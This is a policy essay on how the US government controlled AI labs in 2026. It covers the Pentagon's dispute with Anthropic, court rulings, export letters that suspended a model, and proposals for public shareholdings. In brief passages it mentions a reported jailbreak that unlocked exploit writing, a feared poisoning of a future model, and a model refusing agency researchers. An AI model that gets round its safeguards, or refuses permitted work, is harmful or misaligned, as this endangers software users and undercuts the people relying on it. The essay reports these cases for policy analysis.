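The free speech argument seems strongest if officials order a lab to change the political slant of a model that the public uses. It is much weaker if the armed forces want a separate version for their own computers, because nobody is likely to mistake the answers for the lab's opinions. A safety rule that applies to every lab would be easier to defend than an order that punishes one company for its views. If the government bought the weights and retrained them with its own staff, it would be controlling the output of its own model,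 and most of the objection would no longer apply.

### Emergency powers and purchase

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to a foreign threat by blocking transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Anthropic is partly within its reach, since the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the time of the listing. But blocking TSMC's holding would not give the government everyone else's shares, and the Act gives no general power to run a domestic company. It also exempts "informational materials", which might protect some published models. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not authorise the president's tariffs, so courts would probably be sceptical of a much larger claim over AI labs.

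Older laws give more direct powers in narrower circumstances. The Selective Service Act of 1948, the other statute available to Truman, still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for goods Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A military model might fit that description, but a commercial chatbot hardly does. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one, with compensation for the owners. A government lawyer might try to stretch this to cover data centres. The obvious precedent would be Wilson's takeover of the telephones, though Congress had passed a law specifically to allow it.

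A negotiated purchase avoids most of these problems. The government could buy a whole lab, a copy of one model or several years of research, and the deal could include work that the DPA may not compel. It would need money from Congress and a willing seller. At Anthropic the founders would have to agree, and Amodei promised at the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He was speaking about safety, but the promise suggests he may not welcome an offer. A sale may also not be fully voluntary if the seller knows that export restrictions or a priority order will follow a refusal.

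### Owning a lab without its staff

None of these routes can make researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour except as punishment for a crime, and American courts do not order employees to keep working for an employer they want to leave. The steel comparison is weakest here. The steelworkers were about to strike and the seizure kept them at the mills, whereas seizing a lab could make researchers leave and take with them the unwritten knowledge that the next model depends on.

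Compensation might make it easier for employees to leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Mowshowitz, and many hold shares they cannot fully sell for up to 180 days after the listing. A government that bought those shares for cash would pay employees early and remove one of their reasons to stay. It could replace unvested shares with payments spread over several years, but only for employees willing to accept them.

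The usual reply is that a government has plenty to offer. It could match private pay by running the lab through a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos, instead of paying civil service salaries. Giving each Anthropic employee a $5 million annual bonus would cost $26.5 billion a year, less than 2% of the $1.5 trillion purchase price. The government could also give researchers security clearances to work on problems and data that no private lab can offer them. And it could provide more computing power than any competitor, perhaps by using the DPA.

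Critics of nationalisation tend to underrate this reply. jhallard says that for many leading researchers, the mission, prestige and interesting problems matter more than another million dollars. A public lab with the most chips could attract people for those reasons, as the Manhattan Project did. But better computers will not change the minds of researchers who object to military work. Clearances also exclude some people, even though they attract others. Most require American citizenship, so a classified lab might have to turn away many foreign researchers who wanted to stay.

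## Control without ownership: the Pentagon, Anthropic and the release of new models in 2026

In 2026 the American government took a good deal of control over AI labs without buying or seizing any of them. It used purchasing rules to shut Anthropic out of military work after a dispute about how the armed forces could use Claude. Then its use of export rules took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline for part of June. Congress had written those rules mainly to deal with foreign spies, saboteurs and arms buyers.

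### Anthropic's two limits

Military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms let them use it for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted both limits for some time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

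In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. Amodei thought that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. An agency can already buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and a capable model could turn millions of these records into individual profiles, perhaps without breaking any law. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. That objection might eventually no longer apply as models improve, but the same improvement would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

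Both limits were only promises in a contract. After delivering Claude Gov, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only from a leak. It could then have sued, or refused to sell the next model.

### The ultimatum

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they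 imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so it threatened Anthropic's survival as well as its government sales.

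On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. But on 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

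The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have let it force Anthropic to change Claude.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. If those laws permit an operation, it seems wrong for the head of a software company to be able to forbid it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool they depend on. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

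The problem also grows with the number of suppliers. If Anthropic may set such terms, so may every other company that sells to the armed forces. A military that bought its satellites, maps and AI from ten companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, might have to check all ten lists to know what it could do.

One argument for Anthropic is that companies are ordinarily free not to sell. A manufacturer may turn down a military contract, and an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge for more weight than it can bear. Anthropic knew a lot about how Claude fails, and its objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them. Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and courts may not review their opinions for years. After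 the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved torture and the warrantless interception of Americans' communications. A refusal also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

These positions conflict less than the participants suggested. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon would have respected both principles if it had simply let its contracts with Anthropic end.

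The conflict becomes real if the military has no adequate substitute or if the government punishes a company for refusing. The military probably had a substitute, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, though Palantir's dependence on Claude suggests that switching would be slow and costly. Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for refusing.

### Two courts disagree

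Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because it had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law that originated in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
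| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the contract talks had failed |
| No proper hearing beforehand | Violated Anthropic's rights | Excusable, given the urgency |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

In California, the Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to delivered models, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that anyone in the Pentagon had worried about such risks before the dispute became public. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, and in it Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

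The Washington judges deferred more to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In September the court ruled two to one for the government.

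The majority held that the 2018 law requires no malice, though the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military does with it, even if the company never touched the model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin identified a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and wrote that Anthropic promptly worked to resolve it.

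The majority's reasoning is too broad, because it would let the Pentagon exclude any major lab. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk too.

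Both courts may be partly right about retaliation. The failed negotiations explain quite well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but they hardly explain why Hegseth told thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it in matters unrelated to defence. Judge Lin ruled on that boycott and on the ban across all agencies, while the Washington court considered only the narrower exclusion from military supply.

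Judge Lin did reject Anthropic's claim, based on the 1952 steel ruling, that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She found that Anthropic had not shown this. A president evidently has more freedom to decide what the government buys than to seize a private steel mill.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks the boycott and the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and order contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that contractors have to do so only when a contracting officer tells them in writing.

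### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic has shared only with selected organisations because it is so good at finding security flaws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about both. Officials use such letters to require one company to get an export licence for a particular product without publishing a general rule.

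Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the export requirement covered access by any foreigner anywhere, including those working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. President Biden's government had used the same authority in January 2025 to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and Trump's had cancelled that rule in May. The June letter went further in one respect, because officials had not generally treated a foreigner's use of American software running on a remote computer as an export.

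Little public evidence supports the restriction. The government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, but The Cairo Review reports that the government gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic said the problem was limited. Researchers have jailbroken most widely used models at some point, so the seriousness of this jailbreak depends on what it unlocked. Press reports suggested that it unlocked Fable's ability to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, which would be serious if true.

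On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. For the previous two weeks, foreign researchers at the company had apparently needed a licence to work with the model, even if they had helped to build it. Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the first letter.

A defender of the government could reasonably call this a success. Officials heard of a danger, acted within days and let the model return once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. A formal licensing process might have taken months. But the restriction cut off people who were using Fable to fix security flaws, and businesses that had built it into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Outsiders don't know how serious the jailbreak was, so they can't judge whether the restriction was worth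 the disruption.

### Who decides on a release?

According to The Cairo Review, Amazon started the process when its cloud division told American officials about the possible jailbreak. Amazon stood to lose from a ban because it invests in Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers, though it also stood to gain a little because it builds competing models. It may simply have reported a dangerous flaw, as any responsible company should. Still, a government that acts on such reports needs to verify them independently and let the lab respond, especially when the informant competes with the lab.

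Anthropic would also have found this decision harder to fight than the Pentagon's. The 2018 export law exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, under which courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. Anthropic used those rules successfully in California. It could still have argued that the Commerce Department's letter violated the Constitution, but proving that is usually much harder than showing that officials had poor reasons.

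Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington could withdraw a model. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. America's European allies spent billions on their own system, Galileo, because they could never fully rely on American assurances. A frontier model is harder to duplicate than a satellite network because it goes out of date much sooner. In the meantime, however, foreign customers can turn to Chinese open-weight models, so using export controls too freely could reduce American influence over AI.

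### Voluntary tests and OpenAI's blueprint

Less than two weeks before the Fable letter, Trump had signed the executive order that set up a voluntary system for labs to give officials access to their models before release. The White House had withdrawn an earlier draft in late May. Labs have no legal duty to take part, but those that do get confidentiality, and officials test their models against classified benchmarks.

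Yet The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access. They had good reason to believe this after June, having seen what the Commerce Department could do to a lab it was worried about. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading labs have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced models. If a lab is afraid to decline, a voluntary scheme works much like a licence, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licence normally includes.

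OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed making the tests compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could not block a release, and the lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53.

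The blueprint repeats Altman's theme that elected governments should make the big decisions, but it leaves the decision to release a model with the lab. OpenAI could answer that a published warning would still put some pressure on a lab, because one that ignored it and then caused a disaster would have trouble defending itself in court. OpenAI does not ask for blanket protection from such lawsuits. The risk of being sued might deter a well-funded company that expects to survive, but it would do less to deter one that is running out of money.

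Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, mostly criticises the order of events. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, leaving a gap with no state rules and no working federal ones. Much of the blueprint also depends on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Khan also points out that testing to a deadline depends on having enough staff. If CAISI could finish four evaluations in time and the labs had six models ready, two would be released without a completed test.

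Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. By the end of November Congress had adopted neither plan.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The labs made another set of promises instead of coming under a new law. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) calls this self-policing, which seems fair. An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies published the findings,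 because investors and insurers might react even if the government did not.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton ran the financial markets regulator in Trump's first term, and Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) identifies him as the head of national intelligence. With one official in charge, labs might know whom to contact in government, which they apparently did not in June. But the appointment gives him no new legal power over the labs, which only Congress can grant.

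It also creates a conflict of interest. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An intelligence chief who advises on whether a model is safe to release might prefer to keep its best abilities for his own agencies.

### How China steers its labs

China's government has not needed to seize its labs either. The Cairo Review calls its method "state steering". Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence Chinese public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under official guidance issued that year, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, many of them political, and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer.

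The state also supplies things labs need. The agency that oversees the central government's companies has pushed those companies to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for officials to buy and lease computing services. A lab that wants cheap capacity or government customers has a reason to follow official priorities even without a direct order.

Small shareholdings let officials see how a company is run. In 2021 state-backed investors took a 1% stake in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. The investors clearly wanted influence, since 1% of the profits would matter little to the Chinese state.

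Officials can also simply tell a company what they would like, which can harm the company when they are wrong about the technology. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's and the training ran into persistent problems.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military, and notes that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The first point is disputed, since American officials have claimed that DeepSeek helps the Chinese armed forces. Still, it seems fairly clear that private ownership is a poor guide to how independent a lab is in either country.

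China's filing system is in one way better than what happened to Fable, because it applies to a whole class of services and companies know about it before launch. But it enforces political censorship along with safety, and a Chinese lab could hardly sue the defence ministry, publish its objections and win, as Anthropic did in California.

### Weaker than ownership but easier to misuse

Of the four aims, these measures mostly served public authority. They did little for fair markets, and excluding one of the main suppliers from military contracts probably reduced competition for those contracts. They gave the public no share of the gains. Their record on containing danger is mixed, because in February the government tried to make Anthropic remove limits on a model, and in June it tried to make the company strengthen them. A government can use this kind of control to make AI safer or less safe,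 so people who favour state control for safety reasons need to plan for officials who want weaker limits.

Discretion gives the state less power to contain danger than ownership would. The Commerce Department can send a letter to stop a lab from offering a model to foreigners, but that does not provide inspectors, secure the weights or show researchers how to make the next model safe. Each letter also applies to only one lab. While Fable was offline, OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones.

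It is easier to misuse, however, because it requires so little of the government. Buying Anthropic at its listing price would take an act of Congress and about $1.5 trillion, and everyone would know who was responsible. The government needed only a letter to take Fable offline, with no vote and no compensation. Even the threat of a letter may be enough, and if a lab quietly complies, a court has nothing to review. Other companies saw what happened to Anthropic and may keep their disagreements with the government private.

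A government that misused its power could still do more damage if it owned the labs. An owner can decide what a lab trains, read its customers' data and dismiss staff who object. Anthropic, which the state did not own, could sue, keep its other customers and list its shares in the same year. Having several competing labs outside the government also gives some protection against the abuses of power that Forethought fears from a single project.

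The better alternative to both is probably a law that gives officials a narrow version of the power they used in June. It could let them suspend any lab's model for two weeks on written evidence, which the lab could see and answer, but require a judge's approval for any extension. Some of the evidence would be secret, but federal judges already handle classified material in terrorism and espionage cases. A suspension could then begin as quickly as Fable's did, and the government would have to justify it while it was still in force.

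## Government shareholdings, from Anglo-Persian Oil to OpenAI

Purchasing rules and export letters gave the American government power over the labs in 2026, but no share of their profits. Owning shares can give a government both, depending on the rights attached. Britain bought control of Anglo-Persian Oil in 1914 and let its managers run it. Since 2025 the Trump administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, and Sanders, Trump and Altman have all raised the idea that the public should own part of the labs.

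### Churchill's oil shares

Winston Churchill became the minister in charge of the Royal Navy in 1911, when it was switching from coal to oil. Ships that burned oil were faster and needed fewer men to feed the boilers, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. Churchill did not want the fleet to depend on Royal Dutch Shell and Standard Oil. Investors had set up the much smaller Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1909 to develop oil discovered the year before in Persia, now Iran. It was short of money after building a pipeline and a refinery.

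In 1914 the British government agreed to pay £2.2 million, less than the cost of one of the new battleships, for 51% of Anglo-Persian. The House of Commons approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18, seven weeks before Britain entered the First World War. Most of the money bought newly issued shares, so it went into the business rather than to the existing owners. In a separate contract, the company promised the navy oil for 20 years on favourable terms.

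The government appointed two directors who could veto any decision of the board. The Treasury promised in a letter that they would use the veto only on matters such as foreign policy, defence and the navy's supplies. By most accounts they never formally used it. They may still have had some influence, because managers tend to consult a director who can veto their plans before they act.

The purchase was a great financial success. In 1977 the government sold 17% of the company, by then called BP, for £564 million. This was about a third of the original holding, and the profit on it was enormous even though prices had risen more than tenfold since 1914. The government sold its last large block of shares in 1987.

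The shares did less to secure Britain's fuel. By late 1916 the company met only about a fifth of the navy's needs, according to Yergin's *The Prize*. In October 1973, when Arab producers cut their output, the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP to keep Britain fully supplied at other countries' expense. The government still owned nearly half the shares and had its two directors on the board. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, said he would do so only if Heath put the order in writing, and Heath refused.

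Owning the company also drew Britain into the company's disputes. Iranians came to see the company as an arm of the British state, and by the late 1940s it was paying more in British tax than in royalties to Iran. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, Britain organised a boycott, and two years later British and American intelligence helped overthrow the Iranian prime minister. Foreign governments that already worry about Washington switching off a model would probably trust American labs less if Washington also owned part of them.

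Anglo-Persian shows that a state can own a company for decades without running it, at least if it promises restraint and mostly keeps the promise. It also suggests that a government that wants reliable access to a model should focus on the supply contract. Churchill bought early and cheaply, whereas 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would cost about $560 billion at the listing price, and the founders' special share would still carry more votes.

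### Intel: shares in place of grants

In August 2025 the chip maker Intel agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. It used money it had already promised Intel for building chip factories and making chips for defence.

The government got no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories within five years. Intel no longer had to meet some of the conditions on an earlier grant, including one that would have made it share certain profits.

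The government's Intel shares have done very well. Mike Dolan valued the holding at about $50 billion in a Reuters column in June 2026, and Trump has told *Fortune* that he "should have asked for more". But a soaring market for chips would have lifted Intel's shares in any case, and one successful investment is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The Treasury lost about $11 billion on the shares it took when it rescued General Motors in 2009.

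The public also can't easily see what it owns. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that no public securities filings exist for the government's shares in private companies. Federal budget rules count share purchases as spending and make very little provision for recording returns. An AI fund would need better accounts before anyone could tell whether the public was getting its share.

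### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, who said in 2025 that the government should break up OpenAI, wants the public to have a far larger stake in AI companies than Intel gave up. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would put half of each large AI company into a public fund. He argues that AI models learned from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth they produce.

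The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, payable in shares. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics, so it would reach chip makers and cloud companies as well as labs. Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class. At Anthropic, that would presumably include the founders' special shares, which an ordinary purchase on the stock market would not include.

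A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for neglect or misconduct. The limit on dismissal may not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such limits.

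The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put those goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Alphabet would have to separate Google DeepMind and its data centres from its search engine in that time, whereas AT&T had two years to carry out a breakup it had already agreed to.

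*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's value from current share prices. A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to pay this, so it isn't clear where the cash would come from. Half of Anthropic at its listing price is worth about $550 billion, and 5% of that is $27.5 billion. If the money came from dividends, private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half. Anthropic, which currently makes a loss, would then have to pay out $55 billion a year, about four-fifths of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The fund could instead sell some shares each year, but the public would gradually lose its half.

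The estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly as before. They might well pay less for shares if a commission with other goals held half the votes.

The bill has one sponsor, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. An AFP report published by TAG24, *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, gives it virtually no chance of passing. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that it would also face a challenge in court. Congress can tax without paying compensation, but shareholders would argue that taking half a company is a seizure of property rather than a tax.

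### Voluntary stakes

In early June the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with Altman, about voluntarily giving shares to the government. Trump told reporters the next day that such a deal would be almost "a partnership with the American public". He has since talked of inviting 12 or 15 executives to discuss it. His officials disagreed about where the shares should go. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

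In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, adds that Altman wanted the other leading labs to do the same. He presents the idea as a way for Americans to share in the gains from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possible motives, such as winning over Trump or securing government contracts. These are compatible, and an offer can be good for the public even if the company makes it for selfish reasons. There is no sign of a completed deal. In October Trump said he might consider Intel-style arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising them, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

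In late November Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on, and that it was "probably not too late". *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the start of December White House officials were urging him to consider the idea seriously, but he had not raised it with the company and nobody had named a size or price. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) writes that such a stake would not be free-market capitalism, but that the country abandoned free-market capitalism some time ago.

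### What 5% and 50% are worth

A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking.

If the company creates new shares for the state, it must issue s/(1 − s) new shares for each existing one to give the state a fraction s of the company. This is more than s because the new shares also increase the total.

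| State's holding | New shares for every 100 existing | Value if OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion | What is left to an investor who owned 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | $62.5 billion | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.1 | $125 billion | 9% |
| 50% | 100 | $625 billion | 5% |

If the state pays nothing for its stake, the existing owners lose exactly what it gains. When the state takes 50% in new shares, the company has twice as many shares and the same business, so each share is worth half as much. The investors who put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's listing would lose about $40 billion. If the state pays the market price, as Britain roughly did in 1914, the owners have a smaller part of a company with more cash and lose nothing.

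Sanders's bill would also apply to shares that a company issues later. Suppose OpenAI, worth $1.25 trillion and half owned by the Treasury, raised $50 billion from new investors. It would then be worth $1.3 trillion, and the Treasury would have to hold $650 billion. The new investors would own $50 billion, leaving $600 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $625 billion before. In effect, the Treasury would collect half of whatever the company raised. This rule would stop a company from shrinking the public's half by issuing shares to everyone else, but it would be a heavy burden on labs that need new money every year to cover their losses.

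A voluntary 5% stake would avoid most of this but raise much less money. If every company in Sanders's plan gave 5% instead of 50%, the fund would hold about $700 billion and could pay each American roughly $100 a year.

### Income, votes, board seats and vetoes

A government's "stake" in a company can include any of the following rights without the others.

| Right | What it gives the state | Which of the four aims it serves |
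|---|---|---|
| Income | Dividends, and the proceeds if it sells | A public share of the gains |
| Votes | A say in choosing directors and approving mergers | Public authority, if the holding is large |
| Board seats | Information and a say in major decisions | Public authority, and some containment of danger |
| Golden share | A veto over a list of decisions | Public authority, and containment if the list covers training or release |

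None of these does much to promote fair markets. Votes also give the state only limited control over AI, because shareholders choose directors but seldom decide whether a product goes on sale. With exactly half the votes, Sanders's commission could block a merger but could not force one through. Its directors would have more influence, but only if decisions about releasing a model came before the board.

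A golden share can give the government much more direct control. In 2025 the US government demanded one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It pays no dividend, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, and it reportedly backed down after officials threatened to use the veto. A golden share in an AI lab could require the lab to get the government's consent before releasing a model above some level of danger. The government would need inspectors to know when to refuse, and a golden share in every lab that could build such a model.

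A government can have a right to part of a company's income without owning shares in it. Since January 2026, Nvidia has had to hand over part of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales.

### An owner that also regulates

Suppose the public owned half of Anthropic when the Commerce Department was deciding whether to restrict a model like Fable. If the restriction knocked 10% off the share price, the public fund would lose about $55 billion. A conscientious official might ignore that loss, but their superiors would certainly hear about it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the same point about small stakes. Even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to want the company to grow.

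The Nvidia arrangement already has this problem. The government controls chip exports because some sales might help the Chinese armed forces, but it now earns money each time it allows a sale. Trump has said he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he would not permit certain sales unless the country got "a cut".

Kalash proposes holding the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. He also wants explicit rules that a public stake gives a company no immunity from competition law, exemption from liability or preference in government contracts. These measures would make officials less likely to favor the company, but voters would still have a financial reason to. If every American received $1,000 a year from the fund, a politician who wanted to delay a profitable model would be proposing to cut everyone's payment. Alaska has paid its residents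 a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and politicians there fight bitterly over its size.

Defenders of public stakes can reply that governments already depend on taxes from the industries they regulate, and still close dangerous factories. That is true, but few taxpayers notice when one company pays less tax. A fund that made fewer cash payments to the public and spent its income on research or schools instead would probably create less public pressure on the government.

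Officials may also have a personal interest. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had pushed the price up sharply. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Sanders's bill would make commissioners sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from working for any such company for five years afterwards, but it would not bind the president.

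### Favouritism and common ownership

A government that owns part of one lab has a reason to prefer it to the others. If the Pentagon had held shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic when it switched suppliers in February 2026, nobody could have been sure why it did so. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, expects companies to compete for good relations with the White House instead of for customers.

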